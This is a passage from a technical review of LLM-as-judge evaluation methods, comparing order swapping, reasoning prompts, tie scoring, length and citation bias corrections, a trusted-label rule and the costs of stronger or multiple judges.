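| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 68.0 / 66.0 / 69.5 | 66.5 / 60.0 / 70.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 68.2 / 65.5 / 71.0 | 80.0 / 78.5 / 83.0 / 81.0 |

Swapping the order raised agreement on MT-Bench by about 1 to 5 points but lowered it on LLMBar for every judge, by up to 11 points. Reasoning helped Claude on both test sets but made little difference to Gemini Pro on either. The combined strategy raised Llama's agreement by 4.5 points on MT-Bench but lowered it by 13 points on LLMBar, so an evaluator who tested the strategy only on MT-Bench would have wrongly chosen it for tasks like those in LLMBar.

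Many of the smaller differences could be noise. On MT-Bench, only Claude's and Gemini Flash's gains from the combined strategy remain significant under both of the paper's statistical tests after adjustment for 20 comparisons. On LLMBar, five differences do: the losses from swapping for Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama, Llama's loss from the combined strategy, and Claude's gain from reasoning.

A gain in agreement does not mean that a judge has become less biased toward length. The combined strategy raised agreement on MT-Bench for all four judges other than Gemini Pro, but it also shifted their scores on Soumik's expansion pairs toward longer answers, from −0.04 to +0.28 for GPT-4o and from +0.44 to +0.56 for Llama. The evidence is limited to 50 expansion pairs, but it does not suggest that the strategy worked by reducing length bias.

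Yin and colleagues found that prompted self-critique raised the scores of newer judges in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. An external detector lowered accuracy in five of nine combinations involving three biases outside its training data, while self-critique raised accuracy in all nine.

### Ties as errors

Soumik uses exact-match scoring, which largely explains why swapping helps on MT-Bench and hurts on LLMBar. People called 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs ties, so a tie can be the right verdict there. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie is an error.

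Swapping cannot raise accuracy on LLMBar, except through random variation between calls, because under the tie rule any verdict that becomes a tie counts as wrong, even if it was right before.

Other ways of scoring ties would change this result. Suppose a judge always picks a winner, and is right in both orders on 60 percent of pairs, in one order on 25 percent and in neither on 15 percent. If the evaluator runs the judge once per pair in a random order, accuracy is 60 + 12.5 = 72.5 percent. If the evaluator runs both orders and treats disagreements as ties, accuracy is 60 percent when ties count as errors, 72.5 percent when they count as half correct, and 80 percent when they are dropped, which leaves only three-quarters of the pairs.

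Half credit for ties suits a leaderboard that averages many comparisons. A system that must choose one answer from every pair still has to break ties, and a coin flip would give it the same 72.5 percent on average.

On MT-Bench, swapping increased Gemini Flash's ties from 17 to 51, correcting 31 verdicts and making 12 correct ones wrong. Since swapping mainly changes verdicts that picked a winner into ties, most of the corrected verdicts were probably on pairs that people had called ties. The benefit of swapping therefore depends on how common ties are in the human labels.

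Ties also affect the reasoning results. Claude called 98 MT-Bench pairs ties at baseline but only 14 with the reasoning prompt. If its ties fell similarly on LLMBar, part of its 13-point gain there came from picking a winner more often. With the reasoning prompt, Claude picked the right winner in at least 247 of the 303 MT-Bench pairs where people had a preference, so the extra choices were not random guesses.

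### Stricter prompts and lost distinctions

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* shows how a correction can reduce accuracy more as it gets stronger. It tested five increasingly strict prompts against a bias toward citations. In 100 of the answer pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one without citations supported it more completely. Two annotators agreed that the answer without citations was better in 91 of these pairs.

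With the mildest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always picked the better-supported answer. It did so 71.5 percent of the time with the fourth prompt and 11 percent with the strictest prompt. Nearly all the lost verdicts became ties. The judges still recognized obvious errors, so a test with only such errors would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

The strictest prompt's result is unsurprising, because that prompt required a tie whenever two correct answers differed only in their support or presentation. The fourth prompt let the judge use more complete support as a tiebreaker, yet DeepSeek V4-Flash also fell to 79 percent with it. On a second set of 50 pairs about financial calculations, DeepSeek fell to 46 percent, while Claude stayed at 94 percent. The same wording can therefore correct one judge mildly and overcorrect another. These prompts also warned against favoring length, but the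 pairs tested the effect of citations.

A two-step procedure avoided most of the loss in accuracy. The judge first converts both answers into records that leave out citations but keep the reasoning and note any missing support, then compares the records. With this procedure, the commercial judges picked the better answer at least 97 percent of the time, but it cost more than five times as much as a single call. The first step may already involve some judging, since the judge has to identify missing support.

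### The trusted-label rule

Because the same correction can help or hurt accuracy, Xu and colleagues propose checking it against a small set of trusted labels from people or a strong judge. The evaluator enables the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does. For example, if the uncorrected ranking matches seven of ten labels, the corrected ranking must match at least seven.

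The test of the rule covered 60 pools from five judges, with 100 random sets of labels drawn per pool. A false enable means the rule turned on a correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality. In "spurious" pools, length was unrelated to quality, so the correction should have been on.

| Trusted labels | False enables in 6,000 decisions | Correction enabled on spurious pools | Recall on spurious pools |
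|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 22% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0 | 34% | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0 | 49% | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0 | 59% | 0.76 |
| 60 | 0 | 51% | 0.74 |

The rule produced no false enables in 6,000 decisions, but those decisions reuse the same 60 pools. The data therefore show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the rule would fail on no more than 6 percent of pools.

The rule often misses gains. Even with 40 labels, it did not apply the correction in 41 percent of the cases where the correction would have been appropriate. Recall was 0.76, compared with 0.85 with the correction always on.

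A small set of labels is often inconclusive. Suppose a harmful correction would fix 5 percent of verdicts and break 15 percent. On ten independent labels, it would look better than no correction 12 percent of the time and equally good 24 percent of the time. Because the rule as stated accepts ties, it would enable this correction 36 percent of the time. Requiring a strict improvement would reduce this to 12 percent, but would also reject a helpful correction that fixes 15 percent and breaks 5 percent 36 percent of the time.

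With five labels the two rankings should often tie, yet the correction was rarely on, so the results in the table look more like those of a strict rule. The harmful corrections in the test may also have been unusually easy to detect. An evaluator who adopts the rule should decide in advance what to do when the rankings tie and should not expect to detect a mildly harmful correction with ten labels.

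At July 2026 prices, 40 labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as ranking one pool with GPT-4o-mini. If the evaluator reuses the decision for 100 pools with the same judge and kind of task, the labels add about 10 percent to the cost of ranking them. The decision may no longer hold if the new tasks require longer answers.

### Partial corrections

Evaluators who are unsure how much of the regression slope is bias can deduct only part of it. The table adds a judge with no length bonus to the invented example and compares deducting none, half or all of the slope.

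| Judge's length bonus | Correlation ρ | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 85% | 95% | 80% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 100% | 91% | 80% |

Applying half the deduction is never the worst choice here, but it still makes the unbiased judge less accurate. In tests on real judges, Xu and colleagues weakened the correction by strengthening the prior that pulls the bias terms toward zero. As they made this prior 20 times stronger, Llama kept most of its gain in recall, which fell from 0.32 toward 0.24. Small losses were still possible for judges with little bias.

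The best correction strength does not carry over well between tasks. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Huang and colleagues report their best results on RewardBench when they deduct about 1.4 times the bias they estimate. That could happen if longer answers on RewardBench tend to be worse, because the estimate would then understate the bias. The same multiplier would be a poor choice where longer answers tend to be better. Even a multiplier of 1 lowered five reward models' average accuracy at picking solutions to school mathematics problems from 62.1 to 61.2 percent.

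### Reporting both scores

Leaderboard maintainers can publish corrected and uncorrected scores together instead of choosing a correction strength. With a linear deduction, the gap between two systems changes linearly as the deduction grows, so a system that leads with both no deduction and the full one also leads with every deduction in between. If the order changes, the ranking depends on how much of the credit for length is bias, and the evaluator needs labels or matched pairs to determine that.

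The right score does not always lie between the two scores. On a test set like Neighbor, the right deduction can be larger than the full one. Two scores also do not help in best-of-N sampling or training, which need a single score for each answer.

### A stronger judge

Paying for a better judge can make a length correction unnecessary. Without a correction, GPT-5.1 reached perfect recall on the Moon overviews for about $0.42 per pool, and a recall of 0.93 for $0.28. GPT-4o-mini with the correction reached 0.89 for about $0.014, or $0.154 including 40 trusted labels for a single pool.

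That comparison makes the cheap judge look better than it is. Xu and colleagues took the 0.89 recall from the judge's best budget, about 200 comparisons, and recall was only 0.76 with all 870. An evaluator would not know in advance to stop at 200. The 0.89 figure also assumes that the trusted-label rule enables the correction, but the rule often fails to do so.

A more expensive judge is not more accurate on every task. In Soumik's results, Gemini Flash with the combined strategy agreed with people on 71 percent of MT-Bench pairs, at about $0.001 per pair. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same strategy agreed on 69.5 percent, at about $0.015 per pair. The difference in agreement is too small to favor either judge. On LLMBar, however, Claude with the reasoning prompt was the most accurate configuration in the table, at 87 percent.

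Adding more judges is not a reliable substitute for using a better one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that on RewardBench, a majority vote of nine judges was 92.7 percent accurate, while the best single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 95.5 percent accurate. A majority vote cancels independent mistakes but not shared ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. The dependence was even stronger among accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers.

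Shared errors also weaken the trusted-label rule when the labels come from a strong judge. If the strong and cheap judges both favor elaborate answers, the labels will contain the same bias, and the rule may reject a correction that people would approve. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes and choose a voting method before applying it to new data.
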